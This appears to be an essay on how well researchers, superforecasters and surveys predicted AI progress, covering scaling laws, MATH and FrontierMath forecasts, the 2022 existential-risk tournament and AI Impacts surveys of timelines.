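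Surprise at ChatGPT was also partly about its abilities and partly about its popularity. ChatGPT was a modest improvement on a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and it was easier to use. In a later note to his 2022 essay, Gwern says that nobody inside or outside OpenAI had realised how popular it would be. He had predicted that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly, and he calls this his most important mistake. An expert on neural networks could have been right about what ChatGPT could do and still have been astonished by how many people wanted to use it.

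### The people who expected it

Some researchers had reasons in advance to think that larger models would keep improving. Kaplan and colleagues published their power laws a few months before GPT-3, and the new model's loss followed the same kind of curve. Gwern gives the relation as

L = 2.57 · C^(−0.048)

where C is the computation used for training, in petaflop/s-days (the work done in a day by a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second). GPT-3 used about 3,640 of these, which gives a loss of 1.73. Anyone who trusted the curve had no reason to be surprised by that number.

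The same person could still have been surprised by what the model did. Gwern says the loss had halved since GPT-2, but he appears to have mixed units. His figure of 3.3 for GPT-2 is in bits, while the formula seems to use natural logarithms. In matching units, the loss fell by about a quarter. Nobody could have worked out from either figure that the model would be able to unscramble anagrams from a few examples.

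The LessWrong post *larger language models may disappoint you*, written after GPT-3, accepted the enthusiasts' premise that loss would continue to fall with scale, but predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. It also predicted that they would remain weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities, and that "little will come of it". The claim about being "smart" is too vague to score. The prediction about abstract reasoning looks wrong after the rise in scores on competition mathematics, but it was a prediction about size, and much of that rise came from better training and from extra computation at the time of use.

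The optimists differed from other researchers in believing that falling loss would also bring useful abilities. Some believed this for reasons that had little to do with language models. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, compared the computing power of machines with that of animal brains. According to Gwern, he predicted in 1998 that affordable computers would reach the range between a lizard and a mouse in the 2010s and rival a human in the 2020s. He also expected AI to advance much faster once the hardware was cheap. His model was explicit, but its dates depend on a very uncertain estimate of how much computation a brain does.

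Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a different explanation. He said the ideas already existed, but the field had lacked data, computing power and "conviction" that the combination would work. This sounds more like intuition than calculation. His colleagues were not always so sure. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, recalled of an earlier project, "We kept waiting for the magic to run out." Researchers who expect progress to stop, and continue in order to find out when, can make a discovery they did not predict.

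We can't use I. J. Good's logarithmic score to tell which group had better judgement, because hardly anyone in either group stated probabilities. The list of optimists is also a problem, because Gwern named Moravec, Sutskever and a few others in 2020, when he already knew they had been right. He admits that in 2004 their view struck him as numerology. AI has had many small schools with strong convictions, so one of them was likely to look prophetic eventually. Moravec's dated forecast is the best reply to the suspicion that the optimists were just lucky, because he made it 22 years before GPT-3.

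A model deserves more trust if it keeps working after people adopt it. Gwern listed forecasts in 2022 and has since added notes on how they turned out, some dated 2025. He expected someone to build good music generators, and two companies did. He also expected neural networks to displace older methods for analysing tables of data, which he now judges "largely true". His forecast that the largest vision models would resist images designed to fool them was still unproven in 2025, and his forecast about cautious companies was wrong. He gave no probabilities and marked his own work, so the list doesn't test his calibration. But his most serious error was about how companies and the public would behave, which scaling laws don't predict.

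That pattern suggests that the optimists understood the return to scale better than others did and used intuition to predict particular abilities from it. They had no special gift for predicting AI in general. Others could also easily learn what the optimists knew. One researcher, whose recollection appears on the blog New Savanna, had spent months at Oxford designing network structures by hand. In early 2021 a simpler system beat them because its builders had used vastly more computation. He walked around a park in shock for an afternoon and came away convinced of the value of scale. He then discovered that Moravec had made the case for raw computing power in 1976. His recollection, written about fifty years after that essay, presents the result as something he could have expected if he had read it.

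### How much the testimony can carry

The testimony establishes that AI progress surprised some very well-informed people. Coulom had built the programs that AlphaGo surpassed, and Bengio had helped create the field that produced ChatGPT. Neither had an obvious reason to invent an embarrassing mistake.

A report that "many others" were surprised is much weaker evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field has 10,000 researchers and a new system astonishes 5% of them. Journalists can then quote 500 astonished experts, and they have no story to write about the other 9,500. The bias can also run the other way. A collection of surprised remarks would omit researchers who were unimpressed by GPT-3 in May 2020 and called it obvious a year later, even if they had once thought it impossible.

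A 2022 survey of AI researchers, conducted a few months before ChatGPT's release, is better evidence of how common such surprise was, and scored forecasts from the same years are better evidence of how large it was.

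## Forecasts on mathematics tests, 2021 to 2026

Between August 2021 and October 2022, at least five groups forecast how AI systems would score on the MATH benchmark in later years. Some made their forecasts before Minerva raised the best score from about 7% to 50.3%, and others made theirs afterwards. We can therefore check how far off informed people were and how much they learned from one very large error.

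### What the makers of the test expected

One MATH problem is to count the different pairs that can be chosen from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles. There are six pairs of different colours and one pair of yellows, so the answer is seven. Another problem is to find the product of the real parts of the two complex solutions of x² + 2x = i. The usual school methods rarely lead straight to an answer, so the solver has to find an approach. Hendrycks and colleagues graded the problems from 1 to 5 for difficulty, and their models got at most 15% right even on the easiest grade.

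Hendrycks and colleagues' doubts about scale were specific to MATH. They wrote that very large models were already solving most other text-based tasks, and they expected models to solve a hard test of logical reasoning soon if trends continued. MATH looked different because size barely helped. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 5.2% after seeing a few worked examples, while a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters scored 6.9%. The comparison favoured GPT-2 because they had first trained it on a large collection of mathematics exercises. OpenAI's interface did not allow them to do the same with GPT-3.

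A model with 0.1 billion parameters that had trained on those exercises did about as well as a model 130 times larger that had not. The estimate that scoring 40% would take 10^35 parameters did not account for this effect of training data, because it extended only the trend in model size.

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that progress would need new methods, and that conclusion holds up much better than that number. They also said that a model scoring 40% would be impressive and would affect cheating on homework.

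### The 2021 contest

Steinhardt's forecasting contest, which opened in August 2021, covered three other tests besides MATH. Each test had a prize pool of $5,000, with more of the money on the later dates. These were the Hypermind forecasters' central estimates for the first date, 30 June 2022, with the results:

| Test | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
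| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher than forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising pictures altered to fool the system | 70.4% | Somewhat lower than forecast |

However, forecasters slightly overestimated progress on making image recognition robust against deliberate tampering, so they were not simply pessimistic about AI.

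The size of the MATH miss was partly due to luck, because Minerva's score came out on the day the question resolved. If the question had resolved a day earlier, the forecast would have been too high, and the contest could have been read as evidence that forecasters expected too much of AI.

The forecasts for later years don't depend on that one day, and they were also far too low. The score for June 2023 comes from the resolution of Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, and the score for the end of 2024 comes from that of *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (Barnett, 2021). A best score can't fall, so each result also sets a minimum for later dates.

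| Date | Forecast made in 2021 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2024 | 31% | At least 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | At least 94.8% |

The forecasters expected progress to speed up, but it exceeded their forecasts every year. Their forecast for 2023 was about 49 points too low, a larger error than the one that made the contest famous.

Steinhardt's comments from August 2021 are the closest this episode has to a record of a researcher's intuition. He wrote that he was not sure the top of his own range for 2025 would have included 50%. He also noticed that the forecasters' curve, if extended, would reach 80% in about 2028, and said that this "still just seems wild to me". The best score had passed 80% by the end of 2024. But although Steinhardt felt the disbelief that leads other people to a Moorean reply, he wrote that he assumed the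 forecasters were right and he was wrong.

### Were the forecasters just careless?

Hypermind's website may have made the forecasters look more confident than they were. On some questions it capped the spread of the probability curve, so forecasters who were very unsure could not enter a curve as wide as they wanted. Eli Lifland, who took part and published his forecasts, complained about the cap in his notes on MMLU. He later estimated a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% interval without the cap.

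The cap doesn't explain Lifland's error on MATH, because he had not used all the spread that the site allowed him on that question. He thought that even with a more flexible tool, the result would very probably have landed above his 95th percentile, the score he gave it only a 5% chance of exceeding. His MATH forecast was further off than the group's, and he called it "quite poor".

Steinhardt had also paid a second team, Samotsvety Forecasting, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the MATH score in 2026. He chose the team for its good record and its interest in AI. Its members were better paid and more interested in the subject than the first forecasters, and they had better tools, which let them draw any probability curve they liked. They still gave only about a one-in-four chance to a score above 50.3% in 2026, and Minerva reached that score four years early.

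Forecasters could have done better without knowing anything about Minerva. When a test is new, few people have tried to build a system for it, so the first scores are a poor guide to what existing methods could achieve. On LAMBADA, an older test of language models, scores rose from 7.3% in the paper that introduced it to 49% within a year. Forecasters who had collected a few such histories would have had reason to draw a much wider curve for MATH. The right precedent is easy to pick in hindsight, and nobody has shown that scores on a typical new benchmark rise that fast. But a wide curve would have worsened the forecasters' own score only slightly if accuracy on MATH had stayed at 7%, and would have improved it by several bits given the actual rise.

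### Steinhardt's own forecasts

On 17 July 2022, about two weeks after the contest's first results, Steinhardt published his own probability curves for the best MATH and MMLU scores in June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at his 41st percentile, so he had given a 59% chance of a higher score. The MMLU result fell at his 66th percentile. He had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU, but both results were well within the range he expected.

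He had also published his reasons, so he could check whether he had been right by accident. For MATH, he had listed several possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and better ways of getting them to write out their reasoning, and thought it easy to imagine a total gain of 14 points. The actual gain was about 19 points. Most of the improvements he listed happened, although he had expected only some of them to.

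Steinhardt found two mistakes in his reasoning, which partly cancelled out. He had forgotten that later models would train on more text as well as being larger, which lowered his estimate. He had also assumed that the next record-setting model would build on everything in the last one, Minerva, which raised it. OpenAI's researchers set the next record with a version of GPT-4 that they had trained further on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, compared with Minerva's 26 billion. Steinhardt graded his reasoning as good but not great, and noted that two results were a small sample.

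Users of the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. Their median forecast for the June 2023 MATH score was 76.3%, with the middle half of the probability between 70.7% and 79.5%. The actual score was just below that range, so their forecast was slightly too high.

That verdict depends on the question's rules, however. The paper that set the record also described a better way of choosing among many answers to the same problem, which added about ten points. This method did not count because the researchers had trained it on data that the question ruled out. If it had counted, the score would have been close to 80%, slightly above the crowd's median.

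The rules also barred calculators, which excluded a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs and reached 84.3% in August 2023. Excluding such systems is reasonable for a test of problem-solving, because some competition problems become much easier if a program can try a thousand possible answers. But the higher score is a better measure of what AI could solve by the summer of 2023 using any tool available.

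Hypermind's forecasters made new predictions in August 2022. On MATH, they did better than Steinhardt because their curve was narrower than his and contained the result. On MMLU, the result was far outside their curve for the second year in a row. When their median was 72.5%, Steinhardt had publicly warned that researchers could reach about 74.2% by combining the methods of two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla, without inventing anything. GPT-4 then scored well above both figures. This is a clear case of specialist knowledge improving a forecast, since Steinhardt's warning relied on two particular papers that a generalist might well have missed.

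These results changed Steinhardt's low opinion of researchers as forecasters. In 2023 he ranked the AI experts who had made formal forecasts above the generalists. He said his earlier opinion came from colleagues' hallway remarks, whereas these experts had given numbers and had a small amount of money at stake. Experts who agree to register forecasts may also be better forecasters than those who refuse.

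His explanation suggests that a researcher's first reaction and considered estimate can be very different. If so, the failure of quick judgements is weaker evidence against careful ones. But the hallway conversations took place before Minerva, and most of the experts who wrote down numbers did so after it. Steinhardt's comparison can't show whether the experts were more accurate because they tried harder or because they had just seen a language model score 50% on a test that many people thought was out of reach.

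### The tournament of 2022

The largest comparison of specialists and generalists comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. 169 people took part, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks and related subjects. They answered questions about threats to humanity and many shorter-term questions that could be used to compare their accuracy.

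In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar describes a four-stage process in which participants made forecasts, joined teams, discussed their reasons and revised their numbers. The organisers paid for accuracy and gave prizes for written arguments that helped other people forecast better. Participants stopped revising on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

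Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The two groups' forecasts therefore stayed distinct enough to compare.

The experts were not a representative sample of AI researchers. Participants and readers who discussed Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about advanced AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. There were also few AI specialists. Hadshar gives numbers for two long-range AI questions; five AI specialists answered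 one and nine answered the other.

Four outcomes in AI were known by the middle of 2025. Three were scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages. The fourth was AI systems' gold-medal performance in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest mathematics contest for school students. The probabilities below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, and the surprise in bits is calculated from them.

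| Outcome | Superforecasters | Surprise | AI experts | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 3.4 bits | 21.4% | 2.2 bits |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 3.8 bits | 25% | 2.0 bits |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 2.3 bits | 43.5% | 1.2 bits |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 5.4 bits | 8.6% | 3.5 bits |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four, and the superforecasters were further off each time. For the three test scores, each percentage is most naturally read as the chance that systems would score at least as high as they did. A calibrated forecaster who answered many such questions would average 50%, because results would fall above the forecast's median as often as below it. On these three, the experts averaged 30% and the superforecasters 12%.

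If the three scores were independent, a calibrated forecaster would average 30% or less about one time in eight, and 12% or less about one time in 120. Bad luck could therefore easily explain the experts' misses on the benchmarks, but it is a less likely explanation for the superforecasters' misses. Because the scores are not independent, the evidence of miscalibration is weaker for both groups than these figures suggest.

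The experts were badly surprised by the Olympiad results too. A mathematician who read about Minerva in July 2022 noticed that the Metaculus forecast for Olympiad gold had hardly moved afterward, and wondered if too few people were updating their predictions. The rise from 7% to 50% on competition problems should have raised the odds of success at a harder competition at least a little.

### Why the experts did better on AI

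Some of the AI experts' lead over the superforecasters came from knowing about a recent result. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024. Minerva had reached 50.3% at about the time those forecasts were due. Steinhardt thinks many superforecasters had not heard about this, though the AI experts apparently had.

The superforecasters then raised their numbers. One participant cited Steinhardt's contest and concluded, "So I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress!" The experts' final median for MATH in 2024 was 80%, almost identical to Steinhardt's own 80.7%. In 2021, the Hypermind forecasters had predicted 31% for mid-2024. One surprising result had moved informed opinion by about fifty points. The new forecast was still too low, but by a much smaller margin.

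Private information may also have helped some people. One forecaster who entered both Hypermind's contest and the tournament learned GPT-4's MMLU score many months before the public did, and chose not to forecast that question. Someone who used the score would have seemed very good at predicting AI progress, even though their forecast would not have tested their judgement. We have no evidence that anyone did this, but people who work in the field are more likely to hear such results early.

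A simpler explanation comes from the tournament's questions on climate technology. The experts on that subject also expected more progress than the superforecasters, and there they were further from the truth. Forecasting Research Institute compares the groups' median forecasts for 2024 with what happened:

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
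| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

So in both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the generalists did. This made their forecasts more accurate for AI, which advanced quickly, but less accurate for hydrogen and carbon capture, which did not. The AI experts may have understood their subject better than the superforecasters did. Or specialists may tend to be optimistic about the technologies they work on, and AI happened to be one that advanced quickly. Two fields are too few to tell which explanation is right.

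Across the whole tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, out of 172 questions in all. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to how likely a participant thought a catastrophe was by 2100.

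Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either a no-change baseline or a trend baseline. These baselines were hard to beat because many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change baseline, but they did not beat the trend baseline.

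Forecasters sometimes expect too much progress on tests of this sort, although the tournament's four AI questions might suggest otherwise. In *Question answering on long texts by 2025* (elifland, 2022), a Metaculus question from the same year, the community forecast 80.6 and the result was 69.7. An earlier analysis of Metaculus forecasts on AI had also found weak signs that its users expected more progress than occurred. The forecasts for MATH, MMLU and Olympiad gold all expected far too little progress, but always doubling the crowd's forecast would sometimes make it less accurate.

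### FrontierMath and the end of easy tests

By the end of 2024, the best score on MATH was close to the maximum, and forecasts become accurate but uninformative when a test has so little room for improvement. The Metaculus community's last forecast of the best score at that date was 95%, which required no foresight because the answer was already visible. Its median forecast for June 2025 was 97.2%.

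Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had by then built a harder test called FrontierMath. Its *AI in math* describes the test as a set of expert-level problems meant to find the limits of the best systems. By October 2025, AI systems had between them solved 57% of the problems at least once. The best score for a single system at the end of that year was 40.7%, compared with a median forecast of 40% in the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

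Tier 4 contains the test's hardest problems. QbitAI, a Chinese technology publication, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score when Tier 4 came out in July 2025 was about 5%, or two or three problems out of 50. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best systems.

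The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a revised Tier 4 with 43 problems, according to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Errors in the original answer key could have caused some correct early answers to be marked wrong. But even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and the best system of July 2025 had solved all of them without getting credit, its true score would still have been under 50%, so on any reasonable assumption most of the rise is real.

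A correction that large is also a reason to treat the forecasts with caution. Anyone who predicted a Tier 4 score in 2025 was predicting how often AI systems would agree with a partly wrong answer key, on which even a perfect mathematician could not have scored 100%. Forecasters usually focus on what the systems will be able to do, and few would have thought to allow for mistakes in the test.

The steep rise in Tier 4 scores doesn't by itself prove that anyone had bad judgement. Someone who had studied the similar rise on MATH might have expected it, though scores on MATH took nearly four years to climb, compared with fourteen months on Tier 4.

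Epoch AI has since turned to unsolved problems. Its FrontierMath Erdős test, announced on 1 September 2026, consists of 68 significant questions raised by Paul Erdős that were still open in August. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them. A system has to prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget. The statements are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

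This design removes two of the doubts about the older tests. A system can't have memorised a proof that didn't exist when it was trained, and there is no answer key that could contain errors, though a mathematician could still make a mistake when translating a problem into Lean. The design also tests the reasoning, which didn't count toward scores on MATH.

Forecasters will have even less information about open problems than they had about MATH in 2021, because nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem is. Human scores on MATH at least gave them an idea of where a system stood. Some of Erdős's questions may need one clever trick and others may need decades of new theory, and nobody can tell which until somebody solves them.

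Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that builders of new reasoning tests must now give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only tasks, short tasks, answers that are easy to grade, and human experts who reliably do better than the machine. Most of these also make a forecasting question easier to settle. Forecasters can disagree about whose forecast was right if graders disagree about whether a long piece of work is correct.

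Mathematicians' use of AI is one such measure outside the tests. Epoch AI found that in April 2026, 4% of new mathematics preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledged using AI. In August the figure was 25%, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Authors decide what to acknowledge, so some of the rise may reflect a change in how readily they disclose AI use. Forecasting next year's figure would therefore require judging mathematicians' habits as well as the systems' abilities.

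## What surveys, panels and individual forecasters predicted

Most arguments about AI concern when machines will be able to do all the work that people do. AI Impacts, a research group, has asked machine learning researchers this question four times since 2016, in nearly the same words each time. Unlike predictions of scores on a mathematics test, these forecasts can't be checked yet, but they show how far the field's opinion has moved and how much the answers depend on the wording of the question.

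### Four surveys of AI researchers

The surveys ask about high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider what would be feasible, not what would be adopted.

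The first survey, in 2016, had 352 respondents. Their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2061, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The table shows the three later surveys and the answers to a separate question about when every occupation will be fully automatable.

| Survey | Researchers | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: every occupation |
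|---|---|---|---|
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates for 2022 and 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed paper on the 2023 survey, and the dates for 2024 come from Portfolio. AI Impacts originally reported the 2022 answer as 37 years, or 2059.

The predicted date for machines doing every task hardly changed between 2016 and the summer of 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in about fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. A researcher who reasons well can't expect her date to be earlier next year, because if she did, she would change it now. Without any news, her date should drift slightly later as years pass without such machines. So a shift to 13 years earlier suggests that progress was much faster than the field had expected.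 This is better evidence of widespread surprise than Bengio's remark that many others shared his, because it doesn't depend on who chose to talk about their surprise.

Some of the shift may come from a change in who answered. AI Impacts wrote to authors from two major machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, for the 2022 survey, and added four more conferences and journals in 2023. The respondents in each survey were mostly different people, so the surveys can't show how many individuals changed their minds.

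The latest survey went to 19,874 email addresses and drew 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Researchers at frontier AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to compile its list. The results came out in September 2026, 21 months after the researchers answered, so Sarma and colleagues, writing in April 2026, still gave 2047 as the most recent figure.

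The surveys also ask about narrower milestones, which will be easier to score. In 2023 the researchers gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website and to fine-tune a language model. AI seems to have reached the fine-tuning milestone early. RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning problems that includes fine-tuning GPT-2, assigns human experts a score of 1. Epoch AI puts the best AI score at 1.13 as of the end of 2025, although that result covers only five of the problems.

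The forecasts for mathematics look less accurate. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that the researchers expected AI to take 22 years, until 2045, to prove theorems publishable in top journals, and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. By August 2026, 6% of new mathematics preprints already credited AI with a substantial contribution. Most preprints never reach a top journal, and people worked on these papers too, but 2045 now looks very late.

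However, we should expect to see the early arrivals first. If a milestone comes five years before its forecast date, we can see the error immediately, but we can't call a milestone late until its date has passed. Most of the dates from the 2023 survey are still in the future, so a tally in 2026 will make the researchers look more pessimistic than a tally in 2050 would, even if their errors eventually balance out.

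### Tasks and occupations

The last two columns of the table contradict each other. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation. For any year t, then,

P(every occupation automatable by t) ≥ P(every task automatable by t)

Researchers predicted that machines would be able to do every task decades before they could do every occupation, even though occupations are made up of tasks. In 2023 they gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task by 2047, but of doing every occupation only by 2116. They gave a 10% chance to every task by 2027 and to every occupation by 2037.

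AI Impacts gave each participant a random subset of the questions, so the two groups of respondents should have been alike on average. Their answers probably differed because they pictured different things. A researcher who reads "task" may think of a benchmark, while one who reads "occupation" may think of a nurse or a plumber, whose work includes duties that no benchmark covers. Some respondents may also have read the occupations question as asking about adoption. Even Sarma and colleagues say it requires economic deployment as well as capability, although it asks only when occupations will be automatable.

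The people who ran the survey don't know how much each explanation contributes. In *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 results, thezvi called the gap the weirdest part of the survey and asked what respondents thought 2048 would look like. Taken together, the answers describe a world where machines do everything, including AI research, better and more cheaply than people, yet can't do some occupations for another two generations.

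*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) deals with the contradiction by treating both questions as imperfect measures of the same belief. Combining the answers this way gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The headline result suggests a chance of about 50% by 2048.

Adamczewski also examined how the published dates depend on the analysis. Each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst fits a smooth curve to each researcher's three pairs and then combines the curves, and there are several defensible ways to do both. For example, if three researchers gave 2035, 2047 and 2150 as the years by which they see a 50% chance (these figures are invented), the median would be 2047 and the mean 2077. Averaging their probabilities year by year would give another date, depending on how wide each curve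 was. These choices matter in practice because, as AI Impacts noted, individual researchers disagreed a lot.

The wording effect is a more serious problem for the Moorean reply than the changes over time. The 69-year gap between two wordings is about five times as large as the 13-year shift that followed ChatGPT and GPT-4. A researcher may find it absurd that machines could do every job by 2047, while colleagues think it as likely as not when AI Impacts asks them about tasks. Researchers' sense of what is plausible contains some information, since it changed in response to news, but it is too imprecise about dates to justify rejecting an argument for a date twenty years earlier.

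### Forecasts that came due

Short-range questions can show whether forecasters tend to err in one direction. In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy paid for a tournament of AI questions on Metaculus. Of the 111 questions, 69 had clear answers by June 2023, when Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed the results.

The analysis located each outcome on the crowd's probability curve. If the crowd had no bias, the outcomes should fall evenly across the curves, with as many in the top tenth as in any other tenth. Across all the questions they did, but because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of machine learning papers. It may also have slightly overestimated economic measures such as technology companies' share prices, though chance could explain that.

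Open Philanthropy doubted that the evidence was good enough to support the common view that AI does surprisingly well on tests and then disappoints in real-world use, although this result fits that view. Some of the computing questions were about the TOP500, a list of the world's most powerful supercomputers, which mainly run scientific simulations. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. Most of the questions came due before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

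The crowd wasn't very accurate in either direction. On Metaculus's version of the logarithmic score, higher is better, and a forecaster who treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely gets zero. The crowd averaged 0.70 in this tournament, compared with 2.17 on all the site's numerical questions, and about 30% of its forecasts scored below zero. When it expected too much, it usually missed by a lot. The outcome fell in the bottom tenth of its probability distribution more often than between there and the median.

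Forecasters did much better on benchmarks in 2025. Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, asked its readers to predict the state of AI a year later, and 421 people answered. The table shows their median forecasts and the outcomes, from Epoch AI's analysis. About a third of respondents also gave 80% credible intervals, and the last column shows how many of those intervals contained the outcome.

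| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
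| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

On average, the intervals contained the outcome about 77% of the time, close to the 80% expected of calibrated forecasters. Everyone predicted the same seven outcomes, which are too few to establish that the group was well calibrated. However, the group made no error comparable to the 2021 forecast for MATH.

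Some of the accuracy on FrontierMath came from combining two groups whose forecasts erred in opposite directions. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards.

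Forecasters underestimated the Cybench score by 20 points. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations respondents wrote and suspected two causes. Some respondents thought the tasks sounded hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because skill at hacking would invite scrutiny. Knowing more about the models would not have corrected the second mistake, which was about how companies behave.

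On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters predicted scores that were too high. They reasoned, sensibly, that companies train their models to do well on this benchmark and that scores tend to climb quickly once they rise above the bottom of the range. But the models Epoch AI had tested solved only 87% of the problems between them, so a forecast of 88% required a single system to solve more problems than all of those models had solved together.

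The revenue forecast was the worst. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on an OpenAI number from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents doubled or tripled the starting figure. Tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, still more than $11 billion too low, because revenue grew nearly fivefold. Respondents therefore underestimated an economic effect of AI while being roughly right about test scores, the opposite of the pattern in the Metaculus tournament. They overestimated public concern about technology, predicting more than three times the actual share.

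Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the danger from its models. They gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the autonomous behaviour rating would, and both did. They gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, and that rating rose too. Many had argued that a model was unlikely to invent a truly new threat. But OpenAI's rule also allowed the higher rating if a model gave meaningful help to people with basic training, and models met that condition.

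The AI Digest recruited these 421 people mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X, and they were not typical AI researchers. Of the 73% who reported some experience in AI, four in five had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, whereas the researchers who answered AI Impacts at about the same time gave even odds by 2042. The AI Digest group's good record on benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of how the wider field would have done. It also doesn't show that expecting rapid progress makes people better forecasters, because respondents who expected such machines by 2030 did slightly worse on the benchmarks than those who expected them later. That difference was small enough to be chance.

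### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel comes closer to a fair test of expert judgement because it surveys the same people repeatedly. Its members include AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, and the institute compares their forecasts with those of a sample of the public. According to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts, and the median expert expected much less than the leaders of the main AI companies.

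In late 2025 the panel's median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030 (Forecasting Research Institute, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*). After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

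The experts' error was less serious than it sounds, because the hard set contained only 15 problems. A commenter on the institute's post worked out that 33% meant five solved problems. The experts' 14% was equivalent to about two, so their error for 2026 was three problems. The four best models at the time of the survey had solved one problem each, and two of them had solved the same one, so AI had already solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore added two to that total.

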